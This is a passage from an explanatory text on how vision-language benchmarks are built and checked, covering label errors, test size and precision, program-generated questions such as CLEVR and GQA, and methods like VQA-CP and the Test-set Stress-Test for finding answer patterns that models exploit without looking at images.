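Model B scores two points lower than Model A on the items with correct stored answers but slightly higher overall. This could happen if Model B was trained on leaked copies of the test, or on questions from the same source with the same kinds of mistakes. If both models gave the wrong stored answers equally often, Model A would stay ahead and its lead would shrink only a little. In general, Model B overtakes Model A when e times Model B's lead in m is greater than (1 − e) times Model A's lead in a, where e is the share of items with wrong stored answers, m is how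 often a model gives those wrong answers, and a is its accuracy on the other items.

Label errors also matter more as models improve. A model that answers 98% of the 950 sound items correctly makes 19 real mistakes. If it never gives the wrong answers stored for the 50 defective items, the scoring program will count those items as mistakes too, and 72% of its apparent mistakes will be errors in the benchmark. A developer who studies those mistakes to decide what to fix next will mostly be looking at bad labels.

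### Fewer good items or more cheap ones

Careful checking leaves less money for new items, and a smaller test gives a less precise score. If a model scores p on n independent items, the 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) on either side of p. For a model that scores 80%, the margins are:

| Test | Items | Margin at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Visual Reasoning Tracer | 304 | ±4.5 points |
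| CharXiv, public reasoning questions | 1,000 | ±2.5 points |
| MMMU-Pro | 1,730 | ±1.9 points |
| MMMU, test portion | 10,500 | ±0.8 points |
| VQA dataset, balanced version | 214,354 | ±0.2 points |

Scores for single subjects have much wider margins of error than overall scores. MMMU's public validation set has only 30 questions per subject, so a score of 80% in one subject has a margin of about 14 points either way.

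Adding items to a benchmark reduces the random error in its scores but doesn't correct wrong labels. With a budget of 1,000 hours, one team might spend an hour on each item, skip the checks and produce 1,000 items, 8% of them with wrong labels. Another might spend two hours on each item and produce 500, 2% of them with wrong labels. For a model that scores 80%, the margin of error would be ±2.5 points on the larger test and ±3.5 on the smaller one. But a model that answered every question correctly would score only 92% on the larger test, compared with 98% on the smaller one.

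The cheaper test is good enough to separate weak models from strong ones, but the checked test is better for comparing models near the top, where the gaps in score are about as large as the label error rate. The checked test's wider margin of error matters less here than the table suggests, because both models answer the same questions and part of the random variation cancels out.

A large test also takes more computing time on every run. Joshi and colleagues measured how long each model took on the original datasets using Nvidia H100 chips. Qwen3-VL-8B needed about 39 chip-hours for all nine categories of question, while the version that reasons at length before answering needed about 167. To shorten the test, they selected the items that best separate strong models from weak ones, judged by how closely success on each item tracked a model's overall score. For document questions, 40% of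 the items provided about 90% of the total separating power. Across all categories, the reduced benchmark ran 13 times faster on average.

This makes a small test more informative than its size suggests, but the choice of items depends on the models used to select them. Items that all 27 models failed cannot distinguish between those models, so Joshi and colleagues reserved up to 20% of each subset for such items that the judge had approved. They expect the most useful items to change for larger models, so the selection would need repeating as models improve.

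### Models that draft and check labels

The main argument for using models is that checking an answer is often easier than producing it. Joshi and colleagues rely on this when they let GPT-5.2 judge items that smaller models could not solve. Using a model also saves labour, since their judge examined 20,408 items, which would take people about 3,400 hours at an assumed ten minutes each. Models can also help by drafting questions, since a student who sees ten suggestions about a chart may only need to improve one.

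The objection is that models tend to make the same mistakes. If two independent checkers each miss 10% of the wrong labels, only 1% will get past both. But if they miss the same ones, the second checker adds nothing. The 27 models in the DatBench audit are far from independent, since 21 of them belong to the Qwen and InternVL families. Models from different companies may also share mistakes because they learned from similar data.

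Mistakes shared by the models and the judge could make a benchmark easier where models are weak. If the stored answer is right but all 27 models make the same mistake, the audit flags the item. If the judge makes that mistake too, it will mark the stored answer wrong, and the item will be removed from the benchmark. Keeping some of the failed items after approval does not solve this problem, because the same judge approves them.

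Drafting has a similar weakness. Gemini wrote the questions for Visual Reasoning Tracer from captions, so they could not cover anything the captioning program had left out. Reviewers could reject or repair a draft, but their procedure did not include adding missing questions. CharXiv's students could ignore GPT-4V's suggestions and write their own questions, which reduces the risk, although reading ten suggestions first may still have influenced what they asked.

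People can catch some of these errors without checking every item, as long as they also look at items where the models agree with the stored answer. An audit that flags only the items every model gets wrong would miss those errors. If experts re-answered 200 randomly chosen items and found 5% of the labels wrong, the margin of error would be about three percentage points. That is too imprecise to correct individual scores, but it would show whether a one-point lead between two models is worth taking seriously.

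## Generating questions and answers by program

Wrong labels arise because a person or a model has to judge what is in a picture. A benchmark maker can avoid this by describing a scene first, then generating both the picture and the answers from that description.

*CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) used this method to make 100,000 images and nearly a million questions. The name refers to Clever Hans, a horse of the 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people watching. Each scene has three to ten objects, and each object is a cube, sphere or cylinder, small or large, metal or rubber, in one of eight colours. A program chooses the objects and their positions at random and stores them in a scene graph. Blender, a 3D graphics program, then draws the image.

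Computing the answers requires exact definitions of words like "behind". Johnson and colleagues projected the camera's viewing direction onto the ground and counted one object as behind another if it was further along that direction. They also kept a small gap between objects to make "left" and "right" less ambiguous.

### One question, step by step

Every CLEVR question has a functional program, a chain of basic operations that a computer can run on the scene graph. Some operations filter a set of objects by size, colour, material or shape. Others find everything in a given direction from an object, count a set, compare two numbers or report an attribute.

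Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues (2017), in *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning*, give an example with 20 steps. Are there more matte blocks in front of the small yellow cylinder than red rubber spheres to the left of the large red shiny cylinder? "Matte" means rubber and "shiny" means metal. Here is a made-up scene on which to run it:

| Object | Description | In front of A? | Left of B? |
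|---|---|---|---|
| A | small yellow rubber cylinder | – | yes |
| B | large red metal cylinder | no | – |
| C | small blue rubber cube | yes | yes |
| D | large green rubber cube | yes | no |
| E | small yellow metal cube | yes | no |
| F | small red rubber sphere | yes | yes |
| G | large red metal sphere | no | yes |

The program works through the scene like this:

| Steps | Operation | Result |
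|---|---|---|
| 1 | Take the whole scene | A, B, C, D, E, F, G |
| 2–4 | Keep small objects, then yellow ones, then cylinders | A, C, E, F → A, E → A |
| 5 | Check that exactly one object is left | A |
| 6 | Find the objects in front of A | C, D, E, F |
| 7–8 | Keep rubber objects, then cubes | C, D, F → C, D |
| 9 | Count | 2 |
| 10–13 | From the whole scene, keep large objects, then red, then metal, then cylinders | B, D, G → B, G → B, G → B |
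| 14 | Check that exactly one object is left | B |
| 15 | Find the objects to the left of B | A, C, F, G |
| 16–18 | Keep red objects, then rubber, then spheres | F, G → F → F |
| 19 | Count | 1 |
| 20 | Is 2 greater than 1? | yes |

Johnson and colleagues controlled the number of steps with 90 question families. Each family fixes the overall shape of a program and leaves blanks for the attributes. For instance, "How many red things are there?" comes from a family with blanks for a colour and a material. This question fills only the colour blank, and filling both would make the program one step longer. Each family has about four wordings, some of which crowd workers wrote by rephrasing the originals.

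Filling the blanks at random would often produce bad questions. "What color is the cube to the right of the sphere?" has no single answer if several cubes are to the sphere's right, and if the scene has only one cube, the sphere is irrelevant. The generator therefore checks the scene graph as it fills each blank and drops choices that would cause either problem.

The number of steps in a question can overstate how much reasoning it needs. In the scene above, "Are there more objects than spheres?" takes only five steps and has the same answer as the 20-step question, since 7 is greater than 2. Johnson and colleagues cut steps out of each program until they found the shortest version with the same answer, and called its length the question's effective size. On questions about an object's attributes, models' accuracy fell as the effective size rose but had no clear relation to the full number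 of steps.

### How long CLEVR stayed difficult

CLEVR appeared in December 2016, and models had overtaken people by May 2017.

| System | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| Most common answer for each type of question | 42.1% |
| Model that sees only the question | 47.0% |
| Model that focuses on parts of the image (2016 design) | 69.8% |
| People | 92.6% |
| Relation Network (June 2017) | 95.5% |
| Program-based model (May 2017) | 96.9% |

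Johnson and colleagues (2017) built the program-based model, in which one neural network translates the question into a functional program. The system then assembles a second network from small parts, one for each operation, and runs it on the image. The best version learned from all 700,000 training programs, but a version trained on only 18,000 reached 95.4% accuracy. *A simple neural network module for relational reasoning* (2017) describes the Relation Network, which needs no programs. It applies the same small network to every pair of image regions to detect relations between them.

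The models made fewer mistakes on CLEVR than the crowd workers did. CLEVR answers come from a short fixed list, so the models could not have outscored people by learning the crowd's favourite wording, as a model can on the VQA dataset. The human score is based on 5,500 questions, with a majority vote among three workers on each. People did worst at judging whether two groups were equal in number (79.0%) and at counting (86.7%), which are easy to get wrong in a hurry.

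The stored programs also help researchers see why a model failed. Johnson and colleagues (2017) trained a version of their model only on shorter questions and then gave it the 20-step example. The model produced a 15-step program that counted the large red shiny cylinders instead of the spheres to the left of one, and it answered "no".

### Scene graphs for photographs

Because photographs do not come with descriptions, *GQA* (Hudson and Manning, 2019) started from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs with crowd-written scene graphs. An apple in such a graph has a box marking its position and usually one to three attributes, such as "red". A relation such as "on" links it to a table. The program for "What color is the apple on the white table?" selects the tables, keeps the white one, moves to the apple on it and reports the apple's colour. From 113,018 images, the generator produced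 22.7 million questions, which Hudson and Manning cut to 1.7 million to make the answers more balanced.

This method needs human labour at several points. The crowd workers had described the photographs in their own words, so Hudson and Manning merged the descriptions, partly by hand, into a fixed vocabulary of 1,740 objects, 620 attributes and 330 relations. They removed relations that would sound odd in a question, such as a woman "in" a shirt. They wrote 250 question patterns and derived another 274 from the VQA dataset. They also listed attributes that were too similar to be used as wrong alternatives to each other, such as pink and orange. For the test set, crowd workers described another 5,000 images.

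A CLEVR scene graph lists everything in the scene, but a person describing a photograph may leave out a cup in the background. The stored answer to "Is there a cup?" would then be a wrong "no". To reduce this risk, Hudson and Manning ran object-detection software, set to report even doubtful detections, before treating an object as absent or as the only one of its kind. On 4,000 of the questions, the majority vote among five human answers matched the stored answer 89.3% of the time. The other 10.7% must be a mixture of human mistakes and faulty labels, in unknown proportions.

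The programs also make it possible to check whether a model's answers are consistent. If a model correctly answers "yes" to "Is there a red apple to the left of the white plate?", it should also answer that the plate is to the right of the apple. Hudson and Manning derived these implications automatically. After answering the original question correctly, MAC, the best model they tested, got 81.6% of the implied questions right, compared with 98.4% for people.

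### Recent generators

Step counts suggest a way to grade questions by difficulty. Jahangard, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *JRDB-Reasoning*, did this for recordings that a robot made in crowded places. They defined difficulty as

D = S + R + T

where S is the number of people and objects involved, R the number of spatial relations between them, and T the number of time slots. A question about one person's attributes in a single image has D = 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. A question about three people with two relations between them has D = 6. The generator searches the scene graph and records each step as it builds the question. To count the women looking at the robot, for example, the steps are to find all the people, keep the women, and keep those looking at the robot.

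Programs used the 3D positions of people and objects to compute directions and distances. Annotators labelled what people were doing with objects, such as carrying them, and two other annotators reviewed each label.

| Accuracy on image questions | One person or object | Two, with at least one relation | Three, with at least two relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.8% | 88.5% | 87.1% |
| InternVL 2.5 | 49.9% | 49.2% | 44.6% |
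| Qwen2.5-VL | 36.3% | 33.0% | 27.7% |

Jahangard and colleagues emphasise that models did worse as difficulty rose, but human scores fell more. Between the easiest and hardest levels, humans lost 9.7 points, while the four models tested lost between 4.0 and 8.6. The models already failed at least half of the easiest questions, so most of their trouble probably came from recognising people's attributes in a crowd and had little to do with the length of the reasoning.

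Games are another source of scenes with known contents, because the code keeps track of the state of play. For *Code2Logic* (later renamed Game-RL), Tong, Tang and colleagues (2025) had language models write code for most of 30 games, then ran each game to check it. In Sokoban, where a player pushes boxes around a maze, the generator creates a random map, picks a random series of moves, and applies the game's rules to find where the player ends up. It then writes a question with the correct answer and seven wrong ones. Larger grids make the questions harder. LVLM-Playground, another game-based benchmark, also takes its ground truth from simulators.

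The resulting dataset, GameQA, has about 140,000 questions. On the games that Tong and colleagues also used for training, people scored 84.8%, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 59.0%, and random guessing would score 11.9%. The items are still static, since the generator makes all the moves and the model only predicts the outcome.

Generators can also rewrite existing items. *VICO* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to edit pictures so that a second model solves about half of the new items, roughly the success rate at which the second model learns most. For CLEVR, the editing model changes the scene graph, then software redraws the picture and reruns the question's program. If the question is how many red cubes there are, turning one blue lowers the answer by one.

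For a chart, the editing model changes the table of numbers behind it. The rule for the new answer depends on whether the old answer appears in the table:

- If exactly one cell matches the old answer, the program remembers the cell's row name and column. After the edit, it reads the new answer from the same place.
- If no cell matches or several do, which is common when the answer is a ratio or a difference, the numbers must stay fixed. Only the chart's appearance changes, and the old answer still holds.

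The matching rule works for a question like "What was Peru's value in 2010?" but can fail for one like "What is the highest value?" If Peru had the highest value and the edit adds a country with a higher one, the program would still read Peru's value and give the wrong answer. None of the checks that Lu and colleagues list would catch this.

Such errors may do little harm in training. When 20% of the images in one round were deliberately spoiled, the trained model's average score on eight benchmarks fell only from 66.8% to 66.0%. But a 20% error rate would make a test's scores unreliable, so a benchmark maker who used this method to replace saturated items would need stricter checks.

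Photographs have no table to edit, so Lu and colleagues outline the objects that the question is about, allow changes only elsewhere in the picture, and keep the old answer. Without this protection, an image generator produced a scene with several street lamps and several sculpture-like objects, and the question of where the lamp stood relative to the sculpture no longer had a clear answer.

### What generated items gain and lose

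Almost all the cost of a generator comes from building it. Assuming the work takes 400 hours at $40 an hour, the first 1,000 items cost $16 each, about the same as the earlier estimate for an MMMU item. Across a million items, the cost falls to less than two cents each, plus computing time. However, GQA shows that describing photographs can add a large cost for each new image.

Generated tests can also be hard for recent models. *StateSight* (Lin, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, which newer models have since overtaken, on 300 generated items for each of three spatial tasks. One task shows a tower of cubes, some of them hidden, and asks how many there are. GPT-5.5 scored 33.3% on it and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 18.7%, while 30 people who answered a smaller set averaged 68.8%. Because a program produced the labels, wrong labels are unlikely to explain scores this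 low.

Benchmark developers can also generate new items for each evaluation, which protects against models that have memorised the old ones. This protects less well against a model trained on output from the same generator. Of the 140,352 distinct questions in CLEVR's test set, 17,335 (12%) also appear in its training set, with different pictures.

The scenes in CLEVR are very simple. *Evaluating the Progress of Deep Learning for Visual Relational Concepts* (2020) points out that there are only 3 × 2 × 2 × 8 = 96 possible kinds of object, so specifying one takes less than 7 bits. The program's answers are exact, but they depend on how the dataset's makers defined the words in the questions. When Johnson and colleagues (2017) had people write questions about CLEVR pictures, the writers used "left" and "right" differently from the generated questions.

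Generated questions are also narrower and less natural than those people ask. GQA has no "why" questions and none that require reading text or outside knowledge, and its wording can be awkward, as in "Is the person that is to the left of the man exiting a truck?" GameQA's test questions average 272 words, presumably because each has to explain the game, while questions in the balanced VQA dataset average about six. Tong and colleagues had a language model rephrase their data because the generated text was repetitive.

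Templates can also leave patterns in the answers. Johnson and colleagues tried to make the answers within each question family equally common, but a model that saw only the question still scored about 60% on yes/no questions about whether an object exists. They suspect that questions with more detailed descriptions, such as "large red cube" instead of "red cube", are more likely to have the answer "no". On counting questions, whose answers range from zero to ten, the same model scored 42%. Later benchmarks made from templates, such as VSI-Bench and CV-Bench, also have answer patterns.

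### Does success carry over to photographs?

Early models that did well on CLEVR did much worse when the test changed even slightly. Johnson and colleagues (2017) asked crowd workers to write questions about CLEVR pictures that would be hard for a smart robot, with instructions much like those used for the VQA dataset. The model that scored 95.4% on the generated questions scored 54.0% on these, and 66.6% after training on some of them. Some of the new questions used unfamiliar words, and others needed operations the model lacked, such as finding the object with a unique shape.

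Changing the pictures also lowered accuracy. In one version of CLEVR, cubes come in four colours and cylinders in the other four. Swapping the two sets of colours cut the same kind of model's accuracy from 96.6% to 73.7%. Relation Networks also did worse on more complex datasets, according to *Evaluating the Progress of Deep Learning for Visual Relational Concepts*.

MAC, one of the leading models on CLEVR, scored 54.1% on GQA, which uses photographs. That was only 13 points above a model that never saw the image. The unnatural wording of GQA's questions explains a small part of the low score. When Hudson and Manning gave MAC the functional program instead of the question, its accuracy rose by about six points. MAC also did better when given the scene graph instead of the image, so some of the difficulty was in recognizing what the image showed.

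Training on generated questions about photographs transfers better. The MAC model scored 52.1% on the VQA dataset after training only on GQA, compared with 68.3% after training on that dataset. It scored 39.8% on GQA after training only on the VQA dataset.

More recent models also gain something from training on generated scenes. Tong and colleagues report that training on games raised the average score of one small open model by 2.33% across seven general benchmarks. Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a larger and newer open model, on edited CLEVR scenes, starting from only 2,000 originals. Its score rose from 76.9% to 86.3% on ChartQA and from 55.8% to 64.9% on MMMU. On BLINK and MMVP, which test basic visual perception mostly with photographs, it gained only 1.0 and 2.6 points. Scores varied by up to two points across three of their chart-training runs with different starting samples,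 so the gain on BLINK could be chance.

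## Checking whether the wording gives the answer away

Agrawal and colleagues told the people who wrote questions for the VQA dataset to ask only what required the picture. They then checked the result with a blind test, which means running a model on a benchmark with the images removed. This gives the model's blind score, and its visual gain is the score with the images minus the blind score. These are their results on the open-ended questions:

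| | Overall | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 29.66% | 70.81% | 0.39% | 1.15% |
| Small network, question only | 48.76% | 78.20% | 35.68% | 26.59% |
| Larger network, question only | 50.39% | 78.41% | 34.68% | 30.03% |
| Larger network, question and image | 57.75% | 80.50% | 36.77% | 43.08% |
| People, question only | 40.81% | 67.60% | 25.77% | 21.22% |
| People, question and image | 83.30% | 95.77% | 83.39% | 72.67% |

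Seeing the picture raised the larger network's accuracy by 7.4 points, compared with 42.5 for people. The network gained about two points on yes/no questions and on questions with numerical answers, and 13 points on the rest. On "how many" questions, adding the picture slightly lowered a network's accuracy, from 43.78% to 40.33%.

The small question-only network scored eight points higher than people who had not seen the picture, because it had trained on the dataset's answers. It could learn statistical shortcuts from patterns in the benchmark's questions and answers, for example that most yes/no questions have the answer "yes" and that "2" is the most common number.

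Some of these regularities arose because the workers were looking at the picture as they wrote. Goyal and colleagues point out that people ask "Is there a clock tower in the picture?" about pictures that have one. A program that answers "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" scores 87% on those questions. "Tennis" is correct for 41% of the questions that begin "What sport is". Making "yes" and "no" equally common overall would not fix this, because particular wordings would still favor one answer. The answer is "yes" for 98% of questions that begin "Is there a clock" and "no" for 69% of those that begin "Is the man standing".

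### A second picture for each question

Goyal and colleagues therefore balanced the dataset one question at a time. For each question, a program found the 24 pictures most similar to the original. A worker then picked one for which the question still made sense but the answer was different. For "What is the woman doing?", for example, the new picture had to have a woman in it. Ten other workers answered the question about the new picture. A model that ignores the pictures gives the same answer for both, so it should get at least one wrong.

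The workers found a second picture for about 479,000 questions, which required about 4.8 million new answers. At the crowd-work rates assumed earlier, and with a minute of searching per picture, the repair would cost about $350,000, on top of roughly $410,000 for the original dataset. The repair was also incomplete. For 22% of the questions, workers found nothing suitable among the 24 pictures, often because the question was about a small object or a rare case, such as a banana that is not yellow. For about 9% of the questions, the most common new answer was the same as the old one.

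| | Trained and tested on original | Trained on original, tested on balanced | Trained and tested on balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 48.21% | 41.40% | 43.01% |
| Similar network with image | 54.40% | 47.56% | 51.62% |
| MCB, winner of the 2016 VQA challenge | 60.36% | 54.22% | 59.14% |

Balancing lowered the blind score by about five points and raised the simple network's visual gain from 6.2 to 8.6 points. Training on the balanced dataset instead of the original also reduced how often HieCoAtt, another model of the time, gave the same answer to both pictures in a pair, from 59.9% to 49.4%. But it still answered both correctly in only 17.7% of pairs, up from 13.5%.

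A blind score of 43% is still high, probably in part because the questions without a second picture kept their old patterns. The training and test questions also shared whatever patterns remained, so a model could learn them in training and use them in the test.

### Different answers in training and test

Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, removed that advantage by rearranging the existing questions and answers into a new dataset, VQA-CP (for "changing priors"). They grouped questions that had the same opening words and the same answer. "What color is the dog?" with the answer "white" is in the same group as "What color is the plate?" with the answer "white", but not "What color is the dog?" with the answer "black". They then put each whole group into either the training set or the test set, while making sure that nearly all the words in the test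 questions also occurred in training. In one version, the most common answer to "what sport" questions is "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test.

| | Balanced dataset | VQA-CP made from it |
|---|---|---|
| Most common training answer for the opening words | 32.06% | 8.76% |
| Question only | 43.01% | 15.95% |
| Similar network with image | 51.61% | 19.73% |
| MCB | 59.71% | 36.33% |

The simple network with the image lost 32 points and finished less than four points above its blind counterpart. MCB lost 23 points. The pictures in both halves come from the same collection, so the models had clearly been relying on the wording. But the size of the drop does not measure how well the models interpret images, because the test was designed to make the answers they learned in training wrong.

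That design also created a new shortcut. An answer that is common in VQA-CP's training set for questions with certain opening words tends to be rare for those questions in its test set, and vice versa. In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) exploited this with a program that counted how often each answer followed each opening in training, then guessed at random with the odds reversed. Without using any images, it scored 83% on yes/no questions and 49% on number questions, better than the published methods they compared it with. On questions held back from the training set, it scored only 55% and 11%.

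Published methods often exploited this reversal too, sometimes unintentionally. VQA-CP has no separate set of questions for tuning a model, so most researchers tuned theirs on the test questions. They then checked performance under normal conditions by retraining on the balanced dataset, where the reversal has little effect, so the problem did not show up. Teney and colleagues recommended scoring the same trained model on both kinds of data and focusing on questions with answers other than yes, no or a number, on which their guessing program scored 0.02%.

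### Training a text-only model on the test

Models can learn the patterns in a benchmark's questions even when the benchmark consists only of test questions, as many current ones do. VSI-Bench is an example. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Thinking in Space*, built it from 288 videos of real indoor scenes and more than 5,000 questions, such as how many chairs are in a room or how far apart two objects are. A program wrote the questions by filling in templates with data from 3D scans, except for the route planning questions, which people wrote.

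The score for a numerical answer is the fraction of ten error limits, from 50% down to 5%, that the answer stays within. If a table is 200 cm long and the model answers 176, the 12% error is within eight of the ten limits, so the answer earns 0.8. People averaged 79% on a sample of the questions, 33 points above the best model of 2024. Always giving the most frequent answer for each task scored 34%, and seven of the twelve open models scored below that.

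Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, used the same templates to generate 10,000 questions about other rooms and trained an open model, LLaVA-Video-7B, on them. Its VSI-Bench score rose from 36.7% to 57.1%. Its score without the videos rose almost as much, from 25.9% to 44.7%. The higher VSI-Bench score therefore doesn't show that the model became much better at judging space, since it could have made most of that gain without watching the videos.

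To find such patterns before a benchmark comes out, Brown and colleagues propose the Test-set Stress-Test:

1. Split the test questions at random into five parts.
2. Train a language model on the text of four parts, including the answer options and the correct answers but no images. They used Qwen2-7B, a small open model.
3. Score the trained model on the fifth part. For a multiple-choice question, its score is the probability it gives to the correct option. For a numerical question, it is the VSI-Bench score for its reply.
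4. Repeat until each part has been the fifth one, so that every question has a score from a model that did not train on it.
5. Average the scores and subtract the average of the same model before training.

The subtraction separates the model's prior knowledge from what it learned from the test's text. The procedure takes about 36 minutes for VSI-Bench on one Nvidia H200 chip.

Brown and colleagues ran it on five benchmarks. CV-Bench, introduced in *Cambrian-1* (2024), has 2,638 questions about counting, position, depth and distance, which its makers generated from older vision datasets and inspected by hand. VideoMME tests general video understanding. MMStar's makers had already removed questions that language models could answer without the image. The gains below come from unrounded scores:

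| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7% | 42.7% | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3% | 60.3% | +13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2% | 29.5% | +5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2% | 33.4% | +4.1 |
| MMMU, multiple choice | 34.2% | 33.6% | −0.7 |

The two benchmarks made mainly from templates have by far the largest gains. The CV-Bench figure is the least certain, since it varied between about 13 and 18 points across repeated runs. MMMU's gain is about zero by this measure and 5.4 points if replies are scored only as right or wrong. A model can still answer many MMMU questions without the image, but mostly through knowledge shortcuts, which come from what it learned before it was exposed to the benchmark.

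The stress test can catch patterns that an ordinary blind test misses. On VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions, the untrained model scored 25.5%, about the same as on MMStar and close to the 25% expected from guessing. Training added 13.6 points on VSI-Bench but only 5.4 on MMStar, so the two benchmarks would have seemed equally safe from the untrained scores alone. *Lost on Campus* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, reports a text-only score close to chance and to the score for always giving the most common answer. These checks rule out crude guessing but not subtler patterns that a model could learn by training on similar questions.

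A blind score can also be low because of how the test hides the image. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) reports a test on part of CV-Bench in which models were shown a blank image. They tended to answer "0" to counting questions, presumably because they saw no objects. One scored 4.4%, far below the chance level of 23%, so its score doesn't show whether the wording gives the answers away.

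### What the patterns were

More than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench have the answer "2". Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *ReVSI* that always answering "2" scores 62% on them. The score is higher than the share of correct answers because near misses earn partial credit. For example, answering "2" when there are three objects is off by 33% and earns 0.4 of a point.

In CV-Bench's depth questions, which ask which of two objects is closer to the camera, the answer was "books" in 60 of the 64 questions that offered it, while "bookcase" was never correct in 42. VSI-Bench's questions about object size have a similar weakness, because many kinds of object come in nearly one size:

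| Object | Average longest side | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Dishwasher | 90.4 cm | 3.4 cm |
| Bed | 216.1 cm | 17.2 cm |
| Radiator | 146.3 cm | 110.4 cm |
| Ceiling light | 71.8 cm | 55.8 cm |

Brown and colleagues also trained a random forest, a simpler method that combines many decision trees, on features such as the average size of each kind of object in the training questions. It scored 61.4% on the size questions, relying almost entirely on that average, while always giving the most frequent answer scored 29.9%. The features have to be designed for each benchmark, but training takes seconds and the results show the benchmark's maker which pattern to fix.

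Part of the stress test's scores comes from having questions about the same room in both the training data and the held-out fifth, because a question seen in training may help with another about the same video. Keeping all of a room's questions in the same part lowered the random forest's overall score on VSI-Bench from 43.0% to 38.8%, but it reduced the language model's gain only from 17.9 to 17.0 points.

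### Removing the questions that give themselves away

The stress test also scores each question, so a benchmark's makers can remove the most guessable ones. Removing them changes which of the remaining questions are predictable, so Brown and colleagues' iterative pruning removes questions in batches and repeats the test after each batch. It stops after a set number of removals or when no remaining question scores above a threshold.

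Their published VSI-Bench-Debiased, however, came from filters they wrote by hand for each type of question. One filter looked at how close an object's size was to the average for its kind. The filters removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions, or 54%. Such a cut is bound to lower the blind score, so Brown and colleagues compared it with removing the same number of questions at random. These are the results for the LLaVA-Video-7B model trained on template questions:

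| Version of VSI-Bench | With video | Blind | Visual gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.1% | 44.7% | 12.4 |
| 54% removed by hand-written filters | 48.7% | 32.0% | 16.7 |
| 54% removed by iterative pruning | – | – | 14.1 to 14.7 |
| 54% removed at random | – | – | 12.4 on average |

The hand-written filters clearly had an effect beyond shrinking the test, but it was large for only two of the seven models tested, the two with the highest blind scores on the original. Models that had not learned the patterns had little advantage for the filters to remove. On MMMU, where the stress test found little evidence of such patterns, iterative pruning changed the visual gain no more than removing questions at random did.

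Some patterns remain in the cleaned benchmark, where the trained model's blind score of 32.0% is still well above the 20.3% it had before training. The filters also changed what the overall score measures, because they removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones. Which questions are removed depends on the method, since those marked by the language model and the random forest overlapped by only 6%. Brown and colleagues therefore advise against using the cleaned set as a direct replacement for the original.

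Researchers now use the cleaned version mainly to check claims of progress. VSI-Bench scores have risen quickly, and *SpatialSpeak* (2026) reports 73.0% for a small model, not far below the human average of 79%. *Ouroboros-Spatial* (2026) reports that its larger model scored 63.3% on the original and 57.0% on the cleaned version, and treats the small drop of 6.3 points as evidence of genuine spatial understanding. This is weak evidence, because the model that Brown and colleagues trained dropped by only 8.4 points, although it could have made most of its improvement without seeing the videos. Blind scores on both versions would be better evidence. Comparing two systems is safer, because both answer the same questions. In *SpatialDuet* (2026), a new system's lead over a baseline was about as large on the cleaned questions as on the original ones.

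Zhang and colleagues rebuilt VSI-Bench instead of cutting it down. The benchmark had left out objects that appear only once in a room, which helps explain why "2" was such a common answer. They put some of these objects back and added questions that count two kinds of object together. They also dropped objects of nearly fixed size, such as toilets, and chose refrigerators of unusual sizes. Because many of the original labels were wrong, they relabelled the objects in 381 scenes by hand.

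Models trained specially for spatial questions gained much less over their base models on the rebuilt benchmark than on VSI-Bench. Some of that difference may come from the corrected labels. But when Zhang and colleagues replaced every video frame with a black image for the size questions, several models, including the open model InternVL3.5, still scored surprisingly high.

### Regularities that belong to the world

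Most dishwashers are about 90 cm tall, so a test that leaves out dishwashers of that height is less like a real kitchen. In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue against removing such regularities in general. They write mainly about text, but use the balanced VQA dataset as an example. People constantly rely on default assumptions, such as that an elephant is taller than a zebra or that someone who receives a gift is happy. They argue that balancing these assumptions out of the data would stop models from learning common sense.

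They also argue that balancing cannot fully succeed. If a dataset's makers even out how often each word appears with each answer, pairs of words can still predict the answer. For example, "very good" can predict a positive review even when "very" and "good" separately predict nothing. If the makers even out every combination of words, the text no longer contains any information about the answer, and a model has nothing to learn.

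This second argument is much weaker for VQA, because a model could find the answer in the image even if the question's wording revealed nothing about it, as in the pairs that Goyal and colleagues collected. The first argument mostly concerns training data. A model can still learn that dishwashers are about 90 cm tall, but a balanced test stops it from earning points for that knowledge alone.

The objection does apply to tests meant to predict how a model will do in ordinary use. Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues (2020), in *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?*, complain that VQA-CP's artificial changes do not reflect the real world, where most roses in pictures are red. Their GQA-OOD benchmark keeps the normal training data, groups GQA questions by context, such as the colour of roses, and reports accuracy separately for answers that are common or rare within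 their group. LXMERT, the strongest model they tested, scored 57.7% on common answers and 49.8% on rare ones.

Scoring rare answers separately revealed differences that were not visible in the overall score. Kervadec and colleagues trained one model on GQA's balanced questions and a copy on the raw, unbalanced ones. Their overall scores were nearly the same, at 60.7% and 59.8%, but on the rarest answers they scored 24.6% and 18.3%. Another method had done well only on VQA-CP, where it scored 52.0%. On GQA-OOD's rare answers it scored 32.2%, while the model it was meant to improve scored 42.1%.

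The same distinction applies to VSI-Bench. Its excess of "2" answers comes largely from the makers' decision to leave out objects that appear only once, so removing the excess doesn't make the test less realistic. Dishwashers, however, are about the same size in most homes, so a model can guess their size without watching the video. Questions about them help estimate how often a model will be right in ordinary kitchens, but testing whether it can measure an object from a video requires objects of unusual size. Makers who mark the guessable questions instead of deleting them can report scores with and without those questions from one test.

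## Checking whether a model knows the answer without looking

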